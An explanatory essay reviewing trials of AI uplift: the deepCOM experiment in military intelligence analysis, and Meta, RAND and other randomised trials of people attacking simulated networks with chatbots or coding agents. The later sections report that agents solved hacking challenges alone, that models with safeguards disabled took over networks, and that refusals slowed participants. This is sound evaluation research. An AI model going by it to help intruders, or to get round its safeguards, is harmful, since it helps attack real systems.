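The intelligence cycle is the standard, idealised account of how a decision-maker's question becomes a report. *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) describes five phases. In planning and direction, a customer such as a military commander says what they need to know. Collection gathers material from human sources, intercepted communications, images and public information. Processing makes the material usable, for example by translating it or putting it into a standard format. In analysis and production, analysts combine the material, which may be incomplete or contradictory, into an assessment. Dissemination delivers the assessment to the customer as a report or briefing. The customer's decision often raises new questions, which start the cycle again.

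Summaries are used at two stages of the intelligence cycle. During processing, analysts use short summaries to decide which documents to read, and a bad summary can make them waste some time or skip something important. At the end of the cycle, the report is itself a summary for someone who will never see the documents, so a mistake in it can directly affect a decision. Whoever stole the freight company's forty thousand files would also have to find the few that matter and then work out what those files establish.

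*Emergent Intelligence* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, proposes replacing the intelligence cycle with a real-time exchange between people and AI systems in which collection, analysis and dissemination happen at the same time. This would be faster, but it would remove the gaps between phases, where people also catch mistakes.

### What would count as uplift

A model gives an analyst uplift if it helps them reach a more accurate, better calibrated or earlier judgement than they would have reached without it. It gives uplift to the person who receives that judgement if it leads them to a better decision. Faster reading counts as uplift only if it leads to one of these improvements or lets the same staff answer more questions equally well.

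Calibration concerns stated probabilities. If an analyst gives many different events a 70% chance, about 70% of them should happen. The Brier score is a common measure that reflects both calibration and accuracy:

B = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here *p* is the probability the analyst gave, *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and *N* is the number of events. A perfect score is zero. Suppose seven of ten events happen. An analyst who gave each event 70% scores 0.21. An overconfident analyst who gave each 90% scores 0.25, no better than someone who said 50% every time. A model could cause this overconfidence without getting any facts wrong, if its fluent summary of thin evidence moved the analyst from 70% to 90%.

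Reaching judgements earlier matters most when warning of wars and crises. *AI for Strategic Warning* (2025), from the US think tank SCSP, identifies two promising uses of AI: tracking signs of conflict more accurately with more kinds of data, and setting out possible outcomes immediately after a shock. The second could be particularly valuable for regions that intelligence services usually neglect. A trial of early warning would have to measure false alarms as well as days gained, because a system that predicts every crisis two weeks ahead may also predict many that never happen.

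Better decisions are the hardest outcome to test, because a customer can ignore an accurate report or decide well for unrelated reasons. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), a CETaS study commissioned by Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, used interviews, focus groups and exercises. *SmartBook* (2023), which tested AI-drafted situation reports, recruited both writers and readers. The writers were ten military personnel with one to ten years' experience of intelligence reports, and the readers had served on Canadian government boards. Including both groups makes sense, since a report that saves its writer an hour may still leave out what its reader needs. Testing whether those readers would make better decisions would require giving similar decision-makers different reports on the same problem and scoring their choices.

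### Thirty soldiers and fifty news articles

Nitzl and colleagues recruited 30 students for a randomised experiment on the analyst's task. The students were studying intelligence and security at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, a university of the German armed forces. All were serving soldiers aged 20 to 33.

The exercise concerned a real event. On 4 April 2017, sarin, a nerve agent, killed at least 86 people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. The US, British, French and German governments said that the Syrian air force had dropped the gas. Syria, Russia and Iran said that a conventional air strike had hit a store or factory where insurgents kept the gas. The US responded by firing cruise missiles at a Syrian airfield. The exercise was set a few days after the gas attack, when a military commander wanted a written briefing before deciding what to do.

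Participants worked from 50 news articles. About a third were directly useful, a third mentioned the attack only in passing, as in a stock market report, and a third had nothing to do with it. All 50 contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas", so an obvious search would also return the irrelevant ones.

The researchers randomly gave half the participants the AI functions of an analysis tool called deepCOM. The AI search used a language model to answer complete questions and gave references. The summaries reduced each paragraph to one sentence, which cut articles to a third to a half of their length. A third function tagged people, places, organisations and times. The control group used the same interface with a keyword search, the opening words of each paragraph instead of a summary, and no tags. One participant was excluded because of a technical problem, which left 14 people with AI and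 15 without.

Everyone had 25 minutes to answer factual and analytical questions in their own words, citing at least one article for each answer. They then had five minutes to rate how likely various statements were and how confident they felt. To produce a marking key, the researchers gave the same task, without AI or a time limit, to seven military intelligence experts who had been soldiers for an average of 21.5 years. The experts took 3 hours and 49 minutes on average.

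Participants with AI averaged 18.2 points on the questions, compared with 11.5 for those without. The difference is 6.7 points, and the uplift ratio is about 1.6. In the table, *p* is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the AI had no effect.

| Task | Kind of answer | With AI | Without AI | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short and factual | 3.6 | 2.5 | 0.002 |
| 2 | Longer, open to argument | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.365 |
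| 3 | Short and factual | 3.6 | 2.1 | below 0.001 |
| 4 | Factual but more complex | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.061 |
| 5 | Longer, open to argument | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.219 |
| 6, first part | Factual but more complex | 3.2 | 1.4 | 0.053 |
| 6, second part | Longer, open to argument | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.378 |
| Total | | 18.2 | 11.5 | 0.007 |

Nitzl and colleagues conclude that AI helps mainly with direct factual questions, and less as the material becomes more complex and ambiguous. Their institute's announcement, *New paper on the use of AI in military intelligence* (University of the Bundeswehr Munich, 2025), goes further and presents the benefit as applying only to factual information.

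The table doesn't support such a sharp distinction. On task 5 and the second part of task 6, participants with AI scored about 70% more than those without, a larger proportional gain than on task 1. These differences were not statistically significant because scores varied a lot and the groups were small. Both tasks came near the end, when participants were running out of time. The researchers sorted the tasks by statistical significance and then looked for what the tasks in each category had in common, a method that can easily find a pattern in noise. The idea may still be right, and task 2 fits it well, but testing it would require a larger trial that classified the questions in advance and shuffled their order.

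There is better evidence that the AI search struggled when the correct answer was "none". Two trick questions tested this. One asked which other nations had taken part in the US strike, and the other asked what signs there were of a conventional explosion without a release of gas. The AI search got both wrong because it always found some passage that looked like an answer. Intelligence questions often have this form. If a commander asks which units have crossed a border and none have, a tool that lists some anyway could cause a crisis. Current models are better at reporting that a document doesn't contain an answer, but a trial should still include such questions.

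### Better estimates, the same confidence

In the last five minutes, participants rated each statement on NATO's five-point scale, from highly unlikely (below 10%) to highly likely (above 90%). The researchers measured how far each rating was from the experts' average. The mean distance was 0.85 with AI and 1.04 without, a difference that was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.047).

One statement was that the gas could have been something other than sarin, chlorine or a mixture of the two. Almost all the experts rated this highly unlikely, as did most of the participants with AI. The control group's average was "unlikely", which covers 10% to 40% on the NATO scale. A difference of one step can matter, because a commander might treat a 5% chance of an unknown chemical agent very differently from a 30% chance.

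Finding more facts didn't reliably bring people's estimates closer to the experts'. On task 3, where AI made the clearest difference to factual answers, the control group's estimates were slightly closer to the experts'. On task 4, where the factual gain was uncertain, the estimates of participants with AI were much closer. Small samples may explain part of this mismatch, but it is a reason to measure judgement separately rather than assume it improves with better search.

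Participants rated their confidence as low, moderate or high, and the groups did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.639, for distance from the experts' ratings). On this three-point scale, the experts averaged 2.38 and the participants 2.02. Nitzl and colleagues had expected better answers to bring more confidence. They suggest that time pressure limited participants' confidence, because they knew they hadn't read all the articles.

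A simpler explanation is that the participants were right not to become more confident. On NATO's scale, high confidence requires good evidence from several kinds of collection. Both groups had the same 50 news articles, and AI search could not improve that evidence. But the question they answered mixed the quality of the evidence with confidence in their own judgement, so the result fits either explanation. Either way, these participants did not show the effect that critics of AI summaries worry about most, a rise in confidence without better evidence.

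Afterwards, participants with AI rated the summaries 4.2 out of 5 for usefulness in military analysis, the search 3.4 and the tags 3.1. Three of them stopped using the tags to find articles after seeing errors such as people labelled as places. The participants with AI also thought the tool could speed up analysis, rating this 3.9 out of 5. Nitzl and colleagues find some support for that because the experts took 3 hours 49 minutes on average and the participants took 30 minutes. But these figures don't measure time saved, because the participants had to stop at 30 minutes while the experts had no time limit, and the participants' answers were mostly less complete.

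### Weaknesses of the trial

The test had 29 participants, enough to show the direction of the AI's overall effect but not to estimate its size precisely. A 95% interval calculated from the published averages and standard deviations runs from about 2 to 12 points, so the real effect on this task could have been modest or very large.

The marking key is also a problem because it gave participants points for agreeing with experts who had worked without AI, so they could not earn any for noticing something the experts had missed. Nitzl and colleagues acknowledge this and note that on two questions the AI group averaged 100% of the experts' level. The key also can't reveal a mistake that all the experts shared. Researchers could avoid both problems by using past cases in which the truth is now known, or forecasts that can soon be checked, and scoring the answers with a measure such as the Brier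 score.

Khan Shaykhun was also among the best-reported events of the Syrian war. Participants had to give a citation for every answer, which limited how far they could rely on memory. Prior knowledge is harder to control for in the language model, because its training data probably included reports of the attack. During development, the researchers found that the model added outside knowledge and invented more when it summarised in its own words, so they had it shorten sentences instead. That was a sensible precaution, but familiarity with the event could still have helped the model interpret questions and pick out relevant passages, an advantage that an analyst working on an attack from the day before would not have.

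The control group had only a keyword search, and every irrelevant article contained the likely keywords. Nitzl and colleagues defend this baseline by saying that military analysts usually have nothing better, because their databases sit in secure environments. The comparison is fair for those analysts, but it is less informative about what AI would add for people who already have a good modern search engine. The AI group also had all three AI functions at once, so the gain from summary can't be separated from the rest. The AI search alone might account for most of the improvement.

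Sascha Krstanovic, one of the four authors, worked for Aleph Alpha, a German AI company. In the preprint, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Military Intelligence* (2024), the researchers say they developed deepCOM with that company, but the published paper declares no commercial relationship that could be a potential conflict of interest. Random assignment and a fixed marking key limit the scope for bias, but an independent team should repeat the trial before a defence ministry relies on its numbers.

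Nitzl and colleagues expect experienced analysts to benefit even more than students. In the reverse-engineering study, however, experts gained little, and experienced analysts might too if they already know which articles to skip. But the exercise involved only 50 articles, few enough to handle with an ordinary search. With several thousand, an expert's quick reading would no longer be enough, and everyone could benefit more.

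### From fifty articles to everything a state collects

In *Governing Automated Strategic Intelligence*, Kruus, Thakur and colleagues (2025) argue that states will soon compete on their ability to run "CIA analysts in a data-center", meaning models that combine satellite images, phone-location traces, social media and written documents into one system that officials can query. They conducted what they call a preliminary uplift study of these capabilities and proposed a classification of the "ground truth" questions such a system would answer.

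Questions with a ground truth suit an uplift trial because a marker can check the answers against facts instead of an expert's opinion. But they leave out much of what intelligence services need to know, such as what a foreign leader intends to do, which the leader may not have decided. A preliminary study can show whether people answer particular questions better with a model. Kruus and colleagues make a larger claim about the competitive position of whole countries, which also depends on what a state can collect, how much computing power it has and whether its leaders act on the results.

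Combining more material also creates a risk of counting the same source more than once, which a test on a clean set of documents would miss. Nitzl and colleagues suggest that AI can verify information by comparing sources, since an event that several places report is more credible. This works only if the sources are independent. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% belief that a missile test took place, and each report is three times as likely to appear if the test happened as if it didn't. Three independent reports raise the probability to 87%. If all three copied the same original, they count as one report, and the probability rises only to 43%. A summary stating that "three outlets report a test" would be accurate in both cases.

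An opponent can exploit this by planting the same false story in many places. A good trial would therefore include some deliberately false material and measure how often people believed it with and without the model.

*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* reviews 74 studies of AI in investigations that use public information, sorted into 11 categories. The reviewers considered the studies too varied to pool statistically, so they give no average figure for how much AI helps an investigator.

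### What the CIA has said

The CIA's public statements are mainly about adoption. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said on 9 April 2026 that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that Ellis also promised AI "coworkers" inside the agency's analysis software. These would sort incoming material, flag trends, help draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's standards, but would not "do the thinking for our analysts". He expected officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

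Drafting a report's key judgements, however, is hard to separate from thinking, because they state what the analysts believe and how strongly. If a model writes the first version, the analyst starts by deciding whether to disagree with it, instead of forming a view and then putting it into words.

Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) makes the stronger claim that AI produced the report with no human involvement. It adds that both the CIA and Britain's MI6 were already using AI in 2024. Even if the stronger claim is true, the report is evidence of capability but doesn't establish uplift. To estimate uplift, the agency would have to give the same question and material to analysts without AI, hide from readers which report was which, and later compare both with what happened. The CIA may have done this privately, since intelligence services have good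 reasons to keep such results secret.

ClearanceJobs' *What AI Looks Like Inside the CIA* (2026) describes plans that go beyond summary. The near-term aim is for analysts to arrive in the morning and find the relevant intelligence already sifted and ranked. In the longer term, AI agents would identify gaps in what the agency knows and propose how to fill them. That would give AI a part in the planning phase, where an error would be particularly hard to notice because analysts would never see the intelligence the agency failed to collect. The article presents culture and talent, more than technology, as the main barriers.

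One CIA project bears more directly on whether people and models work better together. In *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System*, Smith and VanderVeen describe war games in which people play with or against characters run by language models. The CIA's digital innovation staff developed the games with In-Q-Tel, a technology investor that works with US intelligence agencies. Their ideal is a result that neither people nor AI could achieve alone. Testing for it would require comparing people alone, models alone and both together, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend.

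The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, has defended moving quickly. "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging tech," he said in a statement quoted in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Waiting does have drawbacks if rival services gain an advantage in the meantime. But an agency can correct its course only if it discovers its mistakes, and when judgements take years to prove right or wrong, it would need deliberate tests to discover them in time.

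### The objection from sensemaking

Many intelligence professionals object that summary misses the core of the job, which they call sensemaking: forming hypotheses, weighing competing explanations, deciding how far to trust each source and arguing with colleagues who disagree. *AI and expertise*, an article a counterintelligence analyst published in *Studies in Intelligence* under the pen name Martin, defines intelligence as something decision-makers delegate. They hand over both their senses and their sense-making to a service because they can't attend another government's private meetings or look at an enemy's missiles themselves. On this definition, an accurate summary of everything the service has collected would give decision-makers only part of what they asked for.

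Models can form hypotheses, so the more serious version of the objection is about how a model's early hypothesis affects the analyst. A fluent explanation of a confusing set of reports may settle how the analyst sees the problem, so that later evidence seems to fit. Under time pressure, the analyst may accept the explanation without looking for an alternative.

The effect could be worse across a whole office. Suppose three analysts are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes. A majority vote among them is right about 90% of the time. If all three adopt the same model's framing, they will tend to be wrong together, and the vote's accuracy could fall to 80%. A trial that tests people one at a time would show no harm, because each analyst would still be right 80% of the time. Researchers could detect the harm by having teams work on the same question.

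Some experimental support for the worry comes from outside intelligence work. In a study of management consultants described by Harvard Business School, those using GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks on a product innovation exercise, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. On a brand strategy case that required more judgement, the consultants without AI were right 84.5% of the time, and those with it did worse. The consultants had no obvious way to tell in advance which kind of task they faced. GPT-4 is several generations old, and a current model might solve the brand strategy case, but analysts could face the same difficulty with harder problems.

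Critics reply that human reports already lose most of the sensemaking. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* points out that reports usually leave out the hypotheses an analyst rejected, the biases weighed in each source and the contingencies considered. It argues that AI could record these steps as the analyst works, producing a searchable log of the analysis instead of a short summary. This would help a colleague who has to revisit the judgement a year later. A minister with ten minutes to read will still want a one-page summary, and the log will help the minister only if somebody checks that the summary reflects it.

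Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, is more worried about moving too slowly. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, also published in *Studies in Intelligence*, he argues that intelligence agencies risk becoming obsolete before they realise it unless they change how they work. His warning is compatible with Martin's definition. If customers can question a capable model themselves, they will have less reason to delegate reading and summary, and the service will have to show that its sensemaking is worth waiting for.

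### Checking a summary against the US analytic standards

Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) sets the standards that US intelligence agencies' analytic reports must meet. The intelligence staff of a US Air Force unit has asked researchers how to verify that AI models comply with them. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* says that models summarize long documents quickly and well enough that analysts may come to depend on them, but that someone has to establish that the summaries are objective, independent of political considerations and traceable to their sources.

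Traceability is the easiest of these to test. A checker follows the citation for each statement in the summary and decides whether the source supports it. But even a high success rate per statement can be too low for a whole report. If each of 20 statements has a 98% chance of being sound, and errors are independent, only about 67% of summaries will have no errors. Checking statements also can't reveal what the summary left out. To test for omissions, researchers could place one important report among 50 others that it contradicts and see whether the summary includes it.

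To test political independence, evaluators could keep the documents the same and change the request. One version might come from an official who clearly hopes a treaty partner is cheating, and another from an official who hopes it isn't. The model fails if its conclusion changes with the request. The same test would be worth running on human analysts, whose careers can depend on the official's reaction.

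Objectivity is harder to assess because someone has to decide what counts as a fair account of disputed evidence. In the Khan Shaykhun case, a summary that gave the two competing explanations equal space would be balanced, but it would mislead if the evidence strongly favoured one. Markers could reasonably disagree about such a summary, so a trial should report how often they disagree.

Human reports don't always meet the standards either. In February 2026, the CIA (2026) announced that Ratcliffe had ordered 19 reports from the previous decade to be retracted or substantially revised. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had selected them after reviewing hundreds, and an internal review led by Ellis agreed that they had failed the standards, including independence from political considerations. Critics can question whether the selection was itself political, since the board advises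 the president. But the episode shows that a fair test of AI summaries needs human summaries as a control, with both marked by people who don't know which are which.

A report can also meet the standards for sourcing and balance but reach the wrong conclusion, or fail them and guess correctly. The standards are useful because nobody can wait for events to settle every judgement, but a model could learn to add the expected caveats and citations without improving the judgement. AI tools that compare drafts with the standards, like those the CIA plans to use, could increase this risk if agencies then use the same standards to measure success.

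IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, has a programme called REASON for this kind of checking. *LLMs to Fill the Void*, an essay by gwaipa, says that REASON has used AI to fact-check analysts' drafts and that models should help with forecasts next. A randomised trial with professional analysts would be a good way to test a drafting aid of this type. Each analyst would write a draft on a question that events will soon settle, and state a probability. Half would then revise with the tool's comments, and the other half would revise alone for the same amount of time. Markers could grade the revised drafts against ICD 203, and Brier scores would show whether the analysts' probabilities had also improved.

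## A randomised trial of 157 people attempting cyberattacks

Researchers have compared people with and without AI more often in hacking than in intelligence analysis. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes an early trial that Meta ran in 2024 while preparing to release a version of its Llama 3 model. In that trial, 62 employees tried to take over simulated machines, first without the model and then with it. RAND, a US research organisation, later ran a larger trial with better models and far more time. Most of the differences reported in both trials were statistically insignificant, which does not show that AI had no effect.

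### Meta's trial in 2024

Half of Meta's 62 volunteers counted as experts because of experience such as professional hacking work or practical hacking qualifications. The other 31 were novices only by comparison, because everyone had to be familiar with a Linux terminal, the text interface from which people usually run hacking tools.

Each person spent an hour attacking one machine using a search engine. After a short break, they spent an hour on a second machine using the search engine and Llama 3 in a chat window. The model had no safety filters, but it couldn't run anything itself, so participants had to copy text between the chat and the terminal. The attack had four phases: finding out which services the machine was running, identifying a way in, getting in and gaining full control. Participants timed themselves, and a reviewer checked their terminal records.

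The novices completed 22% more phases with the model than without it (39 compared with 32, or an average of 1.26 out of four compared with 1.03). No novice gained full control of either machine. The experts completed 6% fewer phases with the model. Neither difference was close to statistical significance (*p* = 0.34 for novices and 0.75 for experts).

The order of the two hours makes even this result hard to interpret. Everyone worked without the model first, so by the second hour they had warmed up and perhaps learned something useful, which would exaggerate the model's benefit. Some may also have been running late for meetings, which would hide it. One participant was reluctant to interrupt the model's long answers because the observers might want the complete output. The researchers randomised which machine came first, and they could also have addressed the order problem by having half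 the participants start with the model.

Participants' opinions of the model were much more favourable than their results. Of the 31 novices, 22 said they had learned faster or more efficiently with the model. But people who gave the model better ratings were barely more likely to have sped up (the correlations were below 0.2). Experts in the reverse-engineering study also praised AI features that hardly improved their understanding.

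Wan and colleagues concluded that any benefits to novices were "marginal and inconsistent", and acknowledged that the trial could detect only large effects. The trial is reasonable evidence that a 2024 chatbot didn't turn ordinary technical staff into capable intruders within an hour. It provides little evidence about smaller gains or longer attacks, or about harder targets, since both machines came from the easiest levels of a commercial training site.

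### Eight hours and three attack chains

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned RAND's trial. Aguirre and colleagues ran it between September 2025 and January 2026 with 157 participants, half of whom had access to AI. Nobody did the task twice, so the trial avoided the order problem in Meta's study.

The researchers divided participants into novices and "technical participants", some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. Everyone had eight hours. The challenges formed three complete attack chains of differing difficulty and covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The AI group used o3 and GPT-5 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 from Anthropic, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google. These were chatbots, so participants had to carry out the attacks themselves.

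| | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from AI in the share completing the easiest chain | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| How much faster those who completed a challenge did so with AI | 2.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Harder chains | Almost nobody finished, with or without AI | Almost nobody finished, with or without AI |

The estimated gains in completion and speed from AI were generally not statistically significant, so Aguirre and colleagues describe the evidence that novices gained more as "limited". The pattern of larger gains for novices matches the reverse-engineering study but differs from the NeuroGrid competition, where weak teams did worse with AI.

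Half of the participants with AI had requests refused, which made them less efficient. The trial therefore measured the models together with their safeguards. Someone with an unrestricted model of the same quality might have gained more.

### What "not significant" leaves open

If the 157 participants had divided evenly across the two skill levels and two conditions, each of the four groups would have contained about 40 people. The following calculation uses that group size with invented success rates, not RAND's figures, to illustrate how much a trial of this size can detect.

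Suppose that 10% of novices would complete the easiest chain without AI and 28% would complete it with AI, a gain of 18 points. With *n* people in each group, the 95% margin of error on the difference is:

margin = 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n]

= 1.96 × √[(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ 40 + (0.28 × 0.72) ÷ 40] ≈ 0.17

The margin of error is about 17 percentage points, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1 point to 35. AI might therefore make almost no difference, or it might raise the share of novices who succeed from a small minority to nearly half.

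Whether the difference in this example is statistically significant depends on the test used. The formula gives a confidence interval that just excludes zero, so the difference counts as significant. Rounded to whole people, the result would be about 4 of 40 against 11 of 40. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives a *p* value of 0.08 for those numbers, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

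A trial can also miss a real effect by chance. If the true rates were 10% and 28%, a trial with 40 people per group would have only about an even chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The next table shows how many people a trial would need for a better chance. The second row uses invented rates for technical participants, who start at a higher rate and gain 5 percentage points.

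| Invented true rates | Margin with 40 per group | People per group for an 80% chance of detection | People per group for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% without AI, 28% with AI | ±17 points | About 75 | About 120 |
| 40% without AI, 45% with AI | ±22 points | About 1,500 | About 2,500 |

Trials of this kind will not settle whether technical users gain 5 points, because that would take thousands of people hacking for eight hours each, and no one is likely to recruit that many. They also cannot easily show that one group gains more than another. In this example, novices gain 13 points more than technical participants, but the margin of error is about 27 points, so the data would also be compatible with technical participants gaining more.

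The harder chains provide firmer evidence about completion. If none of 40 people with AI finishes a chain, the true completion rate with AI is probably below about 7%, so AI cannot have added more than that. When nearly everyone fails in both groups, the result rules out a large gain in completions, but AI could still have helped people get much further before they stopped.

Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, propose 33 guidelines for trials like RAND's. They want researchers to emphasise the size of an effect and its confidence interval instead of a yes-or-no verdict. This would prevent much of the confusion about insignificant results. They also set a stricter threshold of *p* < 0.005 for new claims about cause and effect, partly because many published findings in other fields have failed to replicate.

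That threshold makes sense for a claim that AI makes office workers more productive. It is harder to defend for dangerous capabilities, because Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a real effect there is worse than raising a false alarm. In the example with 40 novices per group, the stricter threshold would cut the chance of detecting an 18-point gain from about a half to about a fifth. A company deciding on safeguards would do better to ask whether it could tolerate an effect at the top of the interval, since a statistically insignificant result shouldn't reassure it if it couldn't.

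### Where the novices gained

The clearest pattern in RAND's trial was that novices gained most from AI on the first questions of each chain, which Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave novices some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue, and did less to improve their execution throughout the task.

AI can raise the completion rate even if it helps only at the start. Suppose 35% of novices without AI and all novices with it get past the opening questions, and 28% of those who get past them in each group go on to finish. The completion rates would then be about 10% without AI and 28% with it.

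*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) describes a similar effect in a case study of novices learning capture-the-flag exercises with an AI agent. The agent provided an overview, structure and guidance, which reduced the mental effort of getting started. A case study can't measure the size of the effect, but this one makes RAND's interpretation more plausible. In Meta's trial, reduced mental effort was the only benefit that was statistically significant in the novices' ratings.

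The finding about motivation is harder to apply to real attackers. People determined to rob a freight company need less encouragement than study volunteers, so a trial may exaggerate this part of the benefit. It may also miss a larger part, because everyone in a trial has already agreed to attempt the task. Outside a trial, an assistant that makes hacking feel manageable could persuade more people to try. That would be volume uplift, which comparing success rates among volunteers can't detect. RAND advises companies to patch known flaws and expect more persistent attackers.

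The speed ratios need similar care, because they cover only people who finished. Suppose that 4 of 40 unaided novices finish, in four hours on average. With AI, four people of the same ability finish in an hour and a half, and seven weaker ones, who would otherwise have failed, finish in six hours. The average time with AI is then about 4.4 hours, so AI appears to slow people down even though it helped all eleven. The same bias could have made RAND's figure of 2.2 too low. The figure could also be too high, because so few people finished that chance may have affected it a lot.

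### The same challenges with an agent

In June 2026, RAND published a re-test of the same challenges using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. Unlike the chatbots in the trial, Claude Code could carry out the attacks itself.

The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. Sperisen and colleagues used simple prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the only other human help was occasional intervention when a process hung. They concluded that attacks non-experts could not carry out in 2025 had become possible for anyone who could install Claude Code.

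At least one run didn't start from scratch, which slightly complicates the times and costs. The model used progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which made the run faster and cheaper. Even if the true cost were several times higher, it would still be trivial for a criminal. Sperisen and colleagues rightly present this reuse as a risk for companies that clean up only partly after a break-in.

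The re-test doesn't overturn RAND's measurement of how much mid-2025 chatbots helped people, which came from comparing participants with and without AI. The re-test had no participants and no control group, so it measured what the AI could do rather than how much it helped people. It also changed both the model and the way it was used, so it can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. Testing the older models as agents and the newer ones in a chat window would help separate the two effects.

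But after the re-test, the trial can no longer be used as a guide to what novices can do. On the harder chains, almost nobody succeeded without AI. If a novice can install an agent, type an ordinary request and succeed most of the time, the uplift on those chains is close to 100 percentage points, which a small trial could detect. It is still uncertain whether novices would manage this as smoothly as RAND's researchers did. A researcher may recognise a hung process more quickly than a beginner, and a single success doesn't show how often the agent would fail.

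By the time RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026, the agents that solved its challenges were publicly available. The finding of insignificant uplift therefore applied to a kind of assistance that was already out of date.

### Twenty pairs of testers with an agent

A controlled experiment published in November 2026 comes closer to measuring how much agents help people. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people and matched them in 20 pairs, mainly by their experience of penetration testing (attacking a network with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses). They randomly chose one person in each pair to receive Claude Code running on a DeepSeek model. The other worked without any language model.

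Each participant had eight hours to test an identical copy of a simulated network. An outsider could directly reach only a few of the machines, and the rest were on internal networks. Nobody told the participants which weaknesses to look for. Experts gave each demonstrated weakness between 1 and 8 points according to its severity.

| | With the agent | Without a model | Agent alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
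| Average score | 66 | 27 | 76 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 | – |
| Average number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Reached the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Tested something out of bounds | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

The person with the agent scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. The gain in reaching the internal network was 50 points, plus or minus about 26, so even the low end of the range is a large effect. This trial was much smaller than RAND's but could still clearly detect an effect this big, which weakens the suspicion that RAND's trial was too small to show anything. If mid-2025 chatbots had helped people this much, RAND's trial would very probably have detected it.

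All 40 participants got into the outer part of the network with or without the agent, but the agent made a difference deeper in. In RAND's trial, by contrast, novices gained most at the start. Both results make sense if AI helps mostly where people would otherwise get stuck, which is at the start for beginners and when trying to move deeper for people who already know how to test a network.

Yu and colleagues argue that people and models together made progress that neither could easily make alone. The comparison with unaided people supports this, but the comparison with the agent is weak because they ran it alone only once. That run failed to reach the internal network, as did seven of the 20 people who had the agent. Even if the agent alone succeeded as often as they did, a single run would fail about a third of the time. Twenty runs without a person would have cost little and been much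 more informative.

The records of what people did are better evidence that they contributed. Participants intervened 1,131 times, and about half of these interventions told the agent what to do next. The largest share came during attempts to extend a successful break-in. When people gave the agent a direction, it switched to a different line of attack 39% of the time, so they were doing more than approving its choices. A stronger model might need less of this help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two newer models, with safeguards disabled, took over a better-defended simulated network without any such help.

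Participants' own skill still mattered. The highest individual score, 158, went to someone working without a model, while the best score with the agent was 135. The unaided group also found 16 weaknesses, 11 of them serious, that nobody with the agent found. The researchers noticed that people using the same agent tended to follow similar paths, which may explain why they missed some weaknesses.

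Participants who had the agent also made 505 attempts on targets outside the permitted area, compared with 8 by the others, although four people accounted for most of the 505. Real criminals have no permitted area, but a company might notice such indiscriminate probing. Nobody was watching for attacks in this trial, so participants had no reason to avoid probing indiscriminately. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include defenders who can detect an attack and respond. They accept that such tests would cost more and that the results would depend on the defenders' skill.

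### What practitioners find difficult

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift trials in fields including biology, cybersecurity and education. Half of the trials they discussed had about 110 participants or fewer. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, before RAND's trial began, and interviewees described many of the difficulties it later faced.

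Several interviewees said that a model can change during a trial without anyone telling the researchers. One, working on a cybersecurity study, found that the same model refused far more often after an update. If this happens halfway through, early and late participants are effectively using different tools. The proposed remedy is for companies to keep a fixed version available throughout the trial and to label every version so that researchers can check which one they are using. Companies could do this easily, but researchers can't make them. Fixing the version would also mean that a long trial measured a model few people still use. RAND's use of five models raises a related problem, because an average across them could hide one that helped much more than the rest.

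People in the control group may also use AI secretly, since a chatbot is much easier to get than the drug usually is in a drug trial. If the true success rates are 10% without AI and 28% with it, and a fifth of the control group cheats and benefits fully, the control group's rate rises to 13.6% and the measured gain falls from 18 percentage points to about 14. The trial would then need over 50% more people to detect the gain as reliably. Interviewees suggested supplying locked-down laptops, monitoring use, keeping the groups apart and offering an amnesty afterwards, so that people could admit to cheating without penalty. The amnesty is a good idea, but dropping those who confess could make the groups less comparable, since the people most tempted to cheat may be the ones who were struggling. Researchers should report the results both with and without them.

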